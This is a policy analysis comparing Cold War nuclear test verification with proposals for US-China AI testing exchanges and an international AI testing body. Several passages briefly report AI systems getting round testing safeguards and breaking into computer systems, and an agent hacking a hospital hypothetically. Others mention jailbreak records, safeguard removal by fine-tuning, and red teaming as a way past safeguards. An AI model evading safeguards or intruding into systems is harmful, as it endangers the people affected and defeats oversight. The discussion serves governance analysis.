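Chinese officials helped review the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, although China was developing its own airliner. Everyone involved wanted to prevent crashes, and nobody had to reveal military secrets. Rivals would find it harder to jointly examine an AI model that could attack computer networks. The closest precedent is from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

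### A dispute over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it and said they would observe the limit, but neither ratified it, partly because they could not agree on how to check compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

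Its evidence came from seismometers thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion shakes the earth, and seismologists can estimate its power, or yield, from the magnitude of the waves. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied explosions at the Soviet site of Shagan River, near Semipalatinsk, in this way. One published formula for that site is

*m* = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion should therefore have a magnitude of about 6.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, reading the magnitude 0.1 too high raises the estimated yield by about a third.

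Geology could cause a larger error. The rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk, so an explosion of the same yield registered a higher magnitude at the Soviet site. American analysts knew this but disagreed about how much to correct for it. If their correction was too small by 0.3 magnitude units, a 63-kiloton Soviet test would have looked like 150 kilotons. To determine the right correction, they needed to know the true yield of some Soviet explosions.

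The American government preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. An instrument at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times the echoes from the crushed end. The pulses travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each metre of lost cable shortens the round trip by ten billionths of a second. Scientists can use the echoes to work out the speed of the shock wave, which at first is higher for a larger explosion, as the physicist Lamb explains.

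Lamb also notes that this method is more intrusive than seismology. Foreign technicians have to work beside the shaft before the explosion, and their cable could pick up electrical signals that give clues to the bomb's design.

### Two explosions, 28 days apart

At their Moscow summit in May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold the Joint Verification Experiment, with one nuclear test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. Delegations had toured both sites that January. The Nevada test took place on 17 August and the Soviet test on 14 September. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that both teams brought their own monitoring equipment to each test so they could compare methods on the same explosion. The visitors saw the preparations around the shaft and took home measurements of the blast, but neither side had to reveal the inside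 of its bomb.

On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It was not neutral, since it wanted Moscow to accept the routine use of CORRTEX, and nobody could have analysed that day's data thoroughly. Outside seismologists later used distant readings to estimate the yield of the Soviet test, and their figure was close to the cable measurements. The experiment therefore also strengthened the case for seismology, the less intrusive method.

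The negotiators kept both methods in the protocol that Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in June 1990. Each country could check the other's larger tests with cables or with seismometers on the other's territory. Visitors had to bring two identical sets of cable equipment. The host chose which set they would use and could examine the other one.

Hecker (2017), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1988, says the experiment helped overcome the verification dispute that had blocked ratification. The treaty took effect in December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. But the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test that October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

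The visits were sometimes tense. In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade, who took part in the negotiations, described political, technical and cultural difficulties, and friction among Nevada workers over the Soviet scientists' presence. Yet Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting American physicists in person had mattered more than the monitoring techniques. Those contacts and the treaty talks led to American visits to Russia's closed nuclear cities in 1990 and 1991, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*.

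### Why the experiment was possible

The scientists only had to determine how well each method measured the yield of an explosion, which they could do without discussing who had the better weapons or how many each side should own. Each country hosted one test and visited the other, so neither had to open its site without seeing its rival's. The two governments had also agreed on the instruments in advance, and a cable that measures a shock wave is easier for a host to accept than a general right to look around.

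Both leaders wanted the work to succeed, and a signed treaty was waiting on it. Without their support, officials at either test site could have cited security reasons to keep the visitors out.

The experiment also carried little risk of teaching either side how to build a bomb, because both had been building them for decades. The yield of an explosion reveals little about the weapon's design. But a test of whether an AI model can make a pathogen or hack into a power station may contain much of the knowledge a rival would want.

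### China outside the Network

China does not belong to the international network of AI institutes. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this exclusion unfortunate, but they want the United States and China to begin with bilateral talks, which might later grow into a wider forum.

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025. It links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them abroad. The laboratory's head, Zhou Bowen, also leads a newer working group on technical standards for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. An American institute looking for a partner would therefore have several candidates, but none could speak for the whole Chinese government.

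The American side has a similar problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. Officials who can approve an exchange may not understand the tests, and the testers may not be allowed to discuss them.

This seems to have hampered the first official talks on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. They may overstate the contrast, since the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, though it does not show whether they sent specialists.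 Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped until 2026.

Chinese President Xi Jinping meanwhile repeated China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The proposed organization would work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

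Some Chinese scholars want cooperation on testing itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises that rehearse AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging methods for evaluating and attacking models, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into a system that the United States defines alone. This condition resembles the equal visits of 1988. Both scholars' views appear in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which notes that they are not official policy.

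### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China announced the dialogue without giving details of its scope.

After their next summit, in Washington in September, each government published its own text. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The quoted passages both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither commits the governments to a joint test.

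The leaders described their aims differently. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI development under human control.

The official plans became clearer about testing in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

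Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in emphasis. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi appealed more broadly for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The statements are compatible, but an agreement about military decisions would not specify what a testing institute may share.

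Trump also used the summit to oppose global AI rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems more willing to make limited arrangements with China than to join a body with many members. Even those arrangements face strong political pressure. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for cyberattacks.

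#### The incident channel

The incident channel may need technical staff before any joint test does. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials could mistake this for an American attack, and a quick explanation might stop them from retaliating.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on and employ technical staff, perhaps within their existing AI safety institutions. Those staff would need to explain what an agent did without handing over the whole record of how it broke in, because another attacker could copy it.

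The channel would work only if each side believed the other's explanation. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua describes the relationship as mutual interest without mutual trust. Regular contact between testers could help, as it did for the nuclear scientists, because engineers can better judge a technical explanation from someone whose work they know.

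### What a joint test could teach a rival

The strongest objection to joint testing is that a good test of a dangerous ability contains information that could help someone gain that ability. The answer key for a biology test might explain how to make a pathogen. A realistic cyber task includes a working attack, and a developer could train a model on it. A record of a successful jailbreak shows how to bypass the model's safeguards, and a rival could use it before the developer fixes the flaw.

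An exchange intended to keep dangerous abilities from non-state actors could end up spreading them to criminals as well as rival governments. Chinese developers release the weights of almost all their models, so if they learned from the exchange how to make a model better at hacking, criminals could soon download the result.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the United States and China share methods and keep access to American models off the agenda. Each country would explain how it assesses and reduces risks, and neither would have to make a concession in return. This would avoid the most obvious leak, but some methods are much more dangerous to share than others. The two analysts include red teaming, and teaching it in detail also teaches how to get past safeguards.

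The table sorts the things testers might share by how much a rival could gain from them. The judgements are illustrative, since there is little evidence on how much a rival learns from a joint test.

| What one side shares | What a rival could gain | Suitable for exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for reporting scores and errors | Very little | Yes |
| General software for running tests | More efficient testing | Yes, if already public |
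| Techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities | Stronger models | Only in outline |
| Dangerous tasks and their answers | Attack steps and training material | No |
| Records of successful jailbreaks | A way past the other side's safeguards | Not before a fix |

The safest items to share are often those China can already get, such as UK AISI's Inspect software and the Network's guidance on automated tests. An official exchange of this material would add little technical knowledge, but it could show each side how the other uses it and which problems the other's testers have not solved.

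Withholding the riskier techniques can also be dangerous. If Chinese testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, they may judge it harmless and let its developer publish the weights, which would expose Americans to the same danger as everyone else. The technique that would have revealed those abilities could also help China build a stronger model, so the United States cannot easily share it for testing alone.

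American testers can partly avoid this problem by downloading a Chinese model with public weights, running their secret tests on it and warning Beijing about the result without revealing the tasks. CAISI examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing the company's permission. But the warning would come only after the weights were public, and Chinese testers cannot do the same for American models whose weights are private. China might see such warnings as one-sided inspection.

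#### A harmless experiment

The two countries could instead hold an equal exchange using harmless test cases. They might choose one American and one Chinese model with public weights, then write new puzzles in which a model has to find flaws in software written for the test. Each country could send ten testers to the other's laboratory for two weeks, for a total of 40 person-weeks, not counting preparation. The host could inspect all the visitors' software beforehand, much as the 1990 protocol allowed hosts to inspect cable equipment.

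The teams would try to get the same scores, and exchange records if their scores differed. The Network's pilot suggests this would be worth doing, since even three friendly institutes at first got different scores on the same maths test. The invented flaws would be useless against real software, though a model trained on the puzzles might still get better at hacking in general. The testers could reduce that risk by keeping the puzzles easy.

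Easy puzzles would also make the experiment less informative. In 1988 the scientists measured real nuclear explosions of the kind the treaty limited. Two AI teams that agree about simple puzzles might still disagree about a model's ability to attack a power grid, because results on harder tasks depend more on the testers' skill and how much computing they pay for.

Neither country could assume that the other tests its unreleased models in the same way. Seismic waves from a large explosion reach foreign instruments without the host's consent, but a developer can keep a worrying test result inside the company. A joint experiment would help the two governments understand the scores they choose to exchange, but they would need another way to find out what the other had left out.

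The political support is also weaker than it was in 1988, when Soviet scientists were in Nevada measuring an American bomb eleven weeks after the Moscow summit. The US and Chinese governments had announced no joint test six months after Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

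## Proposals for an international AI testing body

A joint experiment between the United States and China would leave out most of the countries that use their models. Since 2023, some politicians, researchers and company leaders have wanted an international body, often called an "IAEA for AI", to oversee advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Pope among the early supporters. Belfield adds that nobody had a substantive plan at the time and that critics attacked the idea. More detailed designs followed, and in late 2026 several governments returned to the idea.

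### An agency built on the existing network

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes four institutions that would support one another. Governments would regulate the largest AI models at home. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries complied. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that did not comply. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies.

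National regulation would apply to any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The threshold is based on the size of the training run because developers know that in advance, but often learn what a model can do only after training it. Belfield accepts that a threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more direct. Developers would notify their government before training began and might later have to submit a risk assessment. Independent testers would examine the model, and a regulator might eventually be able to block its release.

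The agency would grow in five stages:

1. National institutes test the newest models.
2. They set up secure ways to exchange data and findings, test models together and perhaps specialise.
3. Governments agree on safety standards at international AI summits, ideally with a permanent secretariat.
4. Monitors compare what companies do with what they promised, at first by reading published documents and the institutes' findings, and later by monitoring chips remotely.
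5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

National institutes have carried out the first stage and begun the second. The Network's members have tested models together but have not announced a shared system for confidential findings. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the agency would now have fewer national rules to harmonise in the United States, which has the most advanced developers.

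In the final stage, inspectors would check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features built into chips. To protect trade secrets, they could open only a random sample of racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. The IAEA's formula for checking containers also gives the number of racks to open. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks and a cheat would need to alter 50 of them. For a 90% chance of finding at least one altered rack, inspectors must check 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/50)), or about 45. Inspecting chips would not reveal whether a model trained on them could help someone make a weapon, so the agency would need AI testers as well as hardware specialists.

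Of the five questions in this comparison, Belfield is clearest about what happens when a company or country refuses to comply. Under his proposal, a company that rejected oversight could not buy enough chips for a large training run, and a country that ignored the agency's standards could not import them in large numbers. State-of-the-art AI chips are easier to control than most goods because few companies make or buy them. He estimates that they make up roughly one in 400,000 chips, and thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies. The chips also go out of date within years or even months, so a country could not escape the ban for long by stockpiling them.

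Testers would get access through national law, and Belfield expects the institutes to share their results with partners, at least confidentially. This is probably too optimistic, since a government may want to keep a finding about cyber attacks to itself. He is vaguest about staff. National institutes would supply the testers at first and the agency would later send its own auditors, but he does not explain how the agency would recruit them or who would pay.

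Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. He cites hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fear of Chinese espionage. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. An agency without China would therefore leave out the second-largest concentration of AI computing, in a country whose developers publish the weights of almost all their models.

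Under the joint project, if several governments owned part of the laboratory that trained a model, their testers might not need a private company's permission to access it. But the project would be far more expensive than a testing body. Belfield expected the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030.

### Certifying regulators instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would borrow from the bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. Belfield explains that this organisation would certify jurisdictions (countries or territories with their own rules), whereas the agency he proposes would monitor companies and data centres directly. He regards this as a difference of degree, since one body could do some of both.

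Certification might work like ICAO's audits. Auditors would check whether a country had an AI law, enough qualified testers, access to unreleased models and a way to make developers fix dangerous faults. National regulators would keep supplying and paying the testers, and developers would not have to show their models to anyone new. The international body could therefore be small. If six auditors spent two weeks with each of the Network's ten members every two years, the five visits a year would take 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 person-weeks, less than two full-time jobs.

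Britain and the United States might well fail such an audit today, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI can require a developer to hand over a model. A standard that required this power would initially exclude the United States, which has the leading developers. Without that requirement, the body would be certifying institutes that any developer could refuse to give a model to.

Certification also needs a penalty for countries that fail it. Belfield notes that the aviation, shipping and financial bodies are not backed by a non-proliferation treaty, as the IAEA is. In aviation, other governments penalize a country with poor supervision by restricting its airlines. Governments could similarly block AI services from uncertified countries, but few would want to cut their own businesses off from American models.

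### What leaders proposed in late 2026

#### The September appeal

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN. Støre compared the institution they had in mind to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The full text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Only five of the Network's ten members were represented: Australia, Canada,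 Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

The signatories want companies to introduce mandatory testing before release, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They ask governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which is close to asking for shared experts. They also want UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

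The appeal is not binding and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also provides no staff or money. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had separately discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Guterres supported exploring a new institution and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The General Assembly decided in 2025 to create the panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance (United Nations, *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*). The panel has places for 40 experts (United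 Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). A new testing body could draw on the panel's advice, but it would still need testers, because the panel's task is to assess evidence for policymakers.

#### The Paris Call

France organised its own declaration. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, including the American treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

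The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the declaration first, with executives from ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not on that list. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were not on it either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

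The Paris Call is more specific about testing than the September appeal. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, which would use the Network's work. Tests would focus on cyber attacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. Developers agreed to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The signatories will also study creating a mechanism for international cooperation.

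They plan to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. This would be a small step towards pooling results. If the formats included the settings behind each score, readers could spot the sort of differences that caused confusion in the Network's pilot. But the results most important to a government assessing whether a model could help with a cyber attack would probably be missing, because they are sensitive.

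France announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without a way to enforce it and "people to do the follow-ups". Macron later suggested a penalty in a message to a UN summit in Barbados, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get market access (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If enough large markets joined, that would give AI testing something like aviation's certificate.

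#### The UN chief's appeal and Britain's G20 plans

At the same summit, on 23 November, Guterres gave states a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

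Guterres also wanted assessments that countries could compare, and more capacity to test AI in local conditions. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for building AI skills has 27 centres, and that he had proposed a global fund for such work. The fund could help countries like Kenya run their own tests, but it would not pay for an international testing team.

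Britain will chair the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during that year. On the day of the Paris meeting, he offered the expertise of UK AISI, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes all six powers that Stanciuc listed as missing from the September appeal, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block an agreement.

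Britain's offer stands out because the team involved already tests advanced models. But the government has not said how many people it would lend or for what work, and UK AISI cannot pass on the access that developers give it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also cited her country's institute as a source of expertise and called for more exchanges on risk assessment. She stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. They could still accept one another's test results, as long as they agreed on what the results meant.

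| Proposal | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September appeal | None, but it seeks expertise for every region | None | Asks developers to grant it |
| Paris Call | None of its own; it would use the Network's work | None announced | Signatory developers promise to help independent experts |
| Guterres's framework | None for testing | A proposed fund for building skills | None |
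| Britain's G20 plans | Expertise from UK AISI, with no numbers | None announced | None |

### The case against a new body

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. There is a serious argument for his position. An international body would mostly test American and Chinese models, while most of its members would have no leading developer and could vote for strict rules that would barely affect them. Testers from many countries would handle models that can find weaknesses in American networks, and one leak could help an enemy attack those networks. The rules might also be out of date before they took effect. Belfield himself notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

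These are good reasons to limit what a body may do and to let governments object to individual testers, as they can with IAEA inspectors. The argument is weaker against a body that compares test methods or audits regulators, which would not need to hold an unreleased model. The United States already accepts some IAEA inspections voluntarily.

Others could argue that existing law and national testing are enough. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether or not the attacker uses AI, and a medicines regulator knows more about medical AI than a new world agency would. National institutes can also act quickly. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, without needing approval from a group of governments. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary oversight at home, and in September technology leaders convened by the president adopted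 a voluntary code of conduct.

Criminal law usually applies after the damage, and it does not help a hospital identify which flaw to repair. National testing protects only countries that have skilled testers and access to the model. Even Britain had no access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it. The company and the White House could have refused an international body too, but it could at least have asked for access on behalf of smaller countries.

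A more technical objection is that nobody can control software the way the IAEA controls uranium. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. He also cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. An inspector who approved the original model would know little about the altered copies.

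Gomes nevertheless supports a body similar to the IAEA. He wants it to rely partly on chips that can confirm what kind of computing they are doing. Older chips can't do this, and people smuggle new ones. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months, or some 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Smuggling on that scale would not support the largest training runs, which Belfield expected to need tens of millions of chips by 2030, but it would be more than enough to run and alter existing models.

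A testing body could be useful without tracking every copy of a model. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can examine the model in one place and the developer can still reconsider the release. Once the weights are public, testers can only warn people. Early access therefore matters much more for AI testers than for nuclear inspectors, who can return to the same store of uranium year after year.

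### How useful is the nuclear comparison?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress its limits. Critics point out that software is hard to monitor, that the IAEA struggles to enforce its rules, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies do much of the development. They add that governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

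Belfield responds to the lack of agreement by arguing that testing will produce the evidence governments need. The events of 2026 partly support him, since the September signatories were responding to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. But the same incidents did not persuade Trump that an international institution should deal with the problem, so evidence of danger may not be enough.

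Belfield also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed because, according to most assessments, it has built agreement on safeguards and detected violations. This is a fair defence of the agency's technical work, but its inspectors still cannot enter Iran's bombed nuclear sites. An AI agency would face the same limit if a major power withheld a model from it.

Researchers also disagree about verification. Hatz reports that Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, thinks the difficulties of verification for AI may be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also want to control chips, but warn against taking the comparison with uranium too far. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights. Their caution matters most for an agency that tries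 to find secret projects, and less for testers invited by a developer, who do not have to detect anything from a distance.

In 1946 the United States presented the UN with the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could make the same complaint about Belfield's proposed agency of American allies, especially if membership determined who could buy advanced chips.

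Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson from the same period, finding that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made governments consider plans that would normally have seemed naive. The AI incidents of 2026 may have had a similar effect, since 20 countries were willing to mention a new institution. But most of the ambitious nuclear plans failed, and the IAEA, created a decade later, had a much narrower role.

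Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers can borrow concepts from it, take warning from past failures and discuss bold ideas more easily. This is a modest defence, since an idea that the IAEA makes worth discussing may still not work for AI.

The debate Hatz describes is mostly about inspection powers, verification and enforcement. The IAEA's methods for finding and using experts depend much less on the physics of uranium than its inspections do, so they may work for AI even if the inspections don't. An AI body could borrow specialists whose governments keep paying them, limit how long staff serve, forbid staff to take instructions from any government, and ask laboratories in several countries to assess the same evidence. It would have to adapt these methods, for instance by setting terms much shorter than the IAEA's usual limit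 of seven years.

Hatz reports that Stein and colleagues would also divide the work between public and private experts. In their proposal, private auditors would examine a company's management and security under public supervision, while public bodies would take part directly in the most important safety tests of models. An international body could then save its scarce testers for work that requires access to dangerous abilities. Private auditors would need strict conflict-of-interest rules, because they may hope for future business from the companies they examine.

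### Three ways to supply the testers

An international body could employ testers permanently, borrow them from a roster, or leave them in national institutes and help governments accept one another's results. The table compares these options on the five questions, assuming arrangements like those in nuclear safety and aviation.

| | Permanent inspectorate | Roster lent by states | National institutes whose results others accept |
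|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the experts? | The body recruits them | Governments nominate them | Each institute uses its own |
| Who pays them? | All members, through dues | Usually the home employer | Each institute's government |
| Who grants access? | Developers, under an agreement with the body | Developers, who may want to approve each visitor | Developers, to an institute they already know |
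| Who sees the results? | The body, then members under its rules | The visiting team, then members | The institute, which decides what to share |
| What if someone refuses? | The body reports it and members choose a response | The same, but a lender can also withdraw its expert | Other governments test for themselves or go without |

Suppose developers release 20 important models a year and each test takes ten people three weeks. The tests would take 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 person-weeks a year. One team of ten could not keep up, because 20 tests in a row would take 60 weeks. Two teams, or 20 people, could manage if developers never released more than two models at about the same time. If each person works 45 weeks a year, the two teams would have 900 person-weeks, leaving 300 for building new tests.

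A permanent team of 20 would cost about £2.2 million a year in salaries at the middle of UK AISI's pay scale, which governments could easily afford. Finding the people would be harder. Twenty testers would be about a fifth of UK AISI's technical staff, or two-thirds of CAISI's if it has about thirty people. If the body hired them from national institutes, the world would have no more testers than before. But permanent colleagues would learn to work in the same way, and no single government could order them to soften a finding.

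A roster would leave experts in their regular jobs, so it would need many more names. If only one expert in four could come at a week's notice, the body would need 80 on its list to have 20 available. ICAO can schedule its audits long in advance, but a new AI model would keep experts busy in those jobs just when the body needed them.

A roster suits work that can wait. Its members could review how an institute runs its tests, help a country with no chemist on its testing staff prepare for a new model, or investigate an accident, as the international team did after the 737 MAX crashes. They could spend a few weeks on such a job and return to their employers with new experience.

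Accepting national results would require the fewest changes. The developer would deal with an institute it already trusted, and other governments could repeat a sample of the tests rather than all of them. This approach also has the best chance of working when the United States does not let a model leave the country. But the rest of the world would depend on CAISI, which stopped publishing its assessments in 2026. Foreign governments would need at least a private copy of its records, and they might still suspect that the White House had chosen what to include.

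Governments could combine the three. National institutes would test unreleased models, experts from a roster would check the institutes' methods, and a permanent office of perhaps a dozen people would run the roster, maintain common standards and organise comparison exercises on public models. The office would be somewhat like the permanent secretariat Belfield suggests for the AI summits. Because its staff would not handle unreleased models, the US government would have less reason to object. The Paris signatories could start with this office, since they have already promised to use the Network's work and to study a mechanism for cooperation. A full inspectorate would make more sense once governments had given testers a legal right to examine models.
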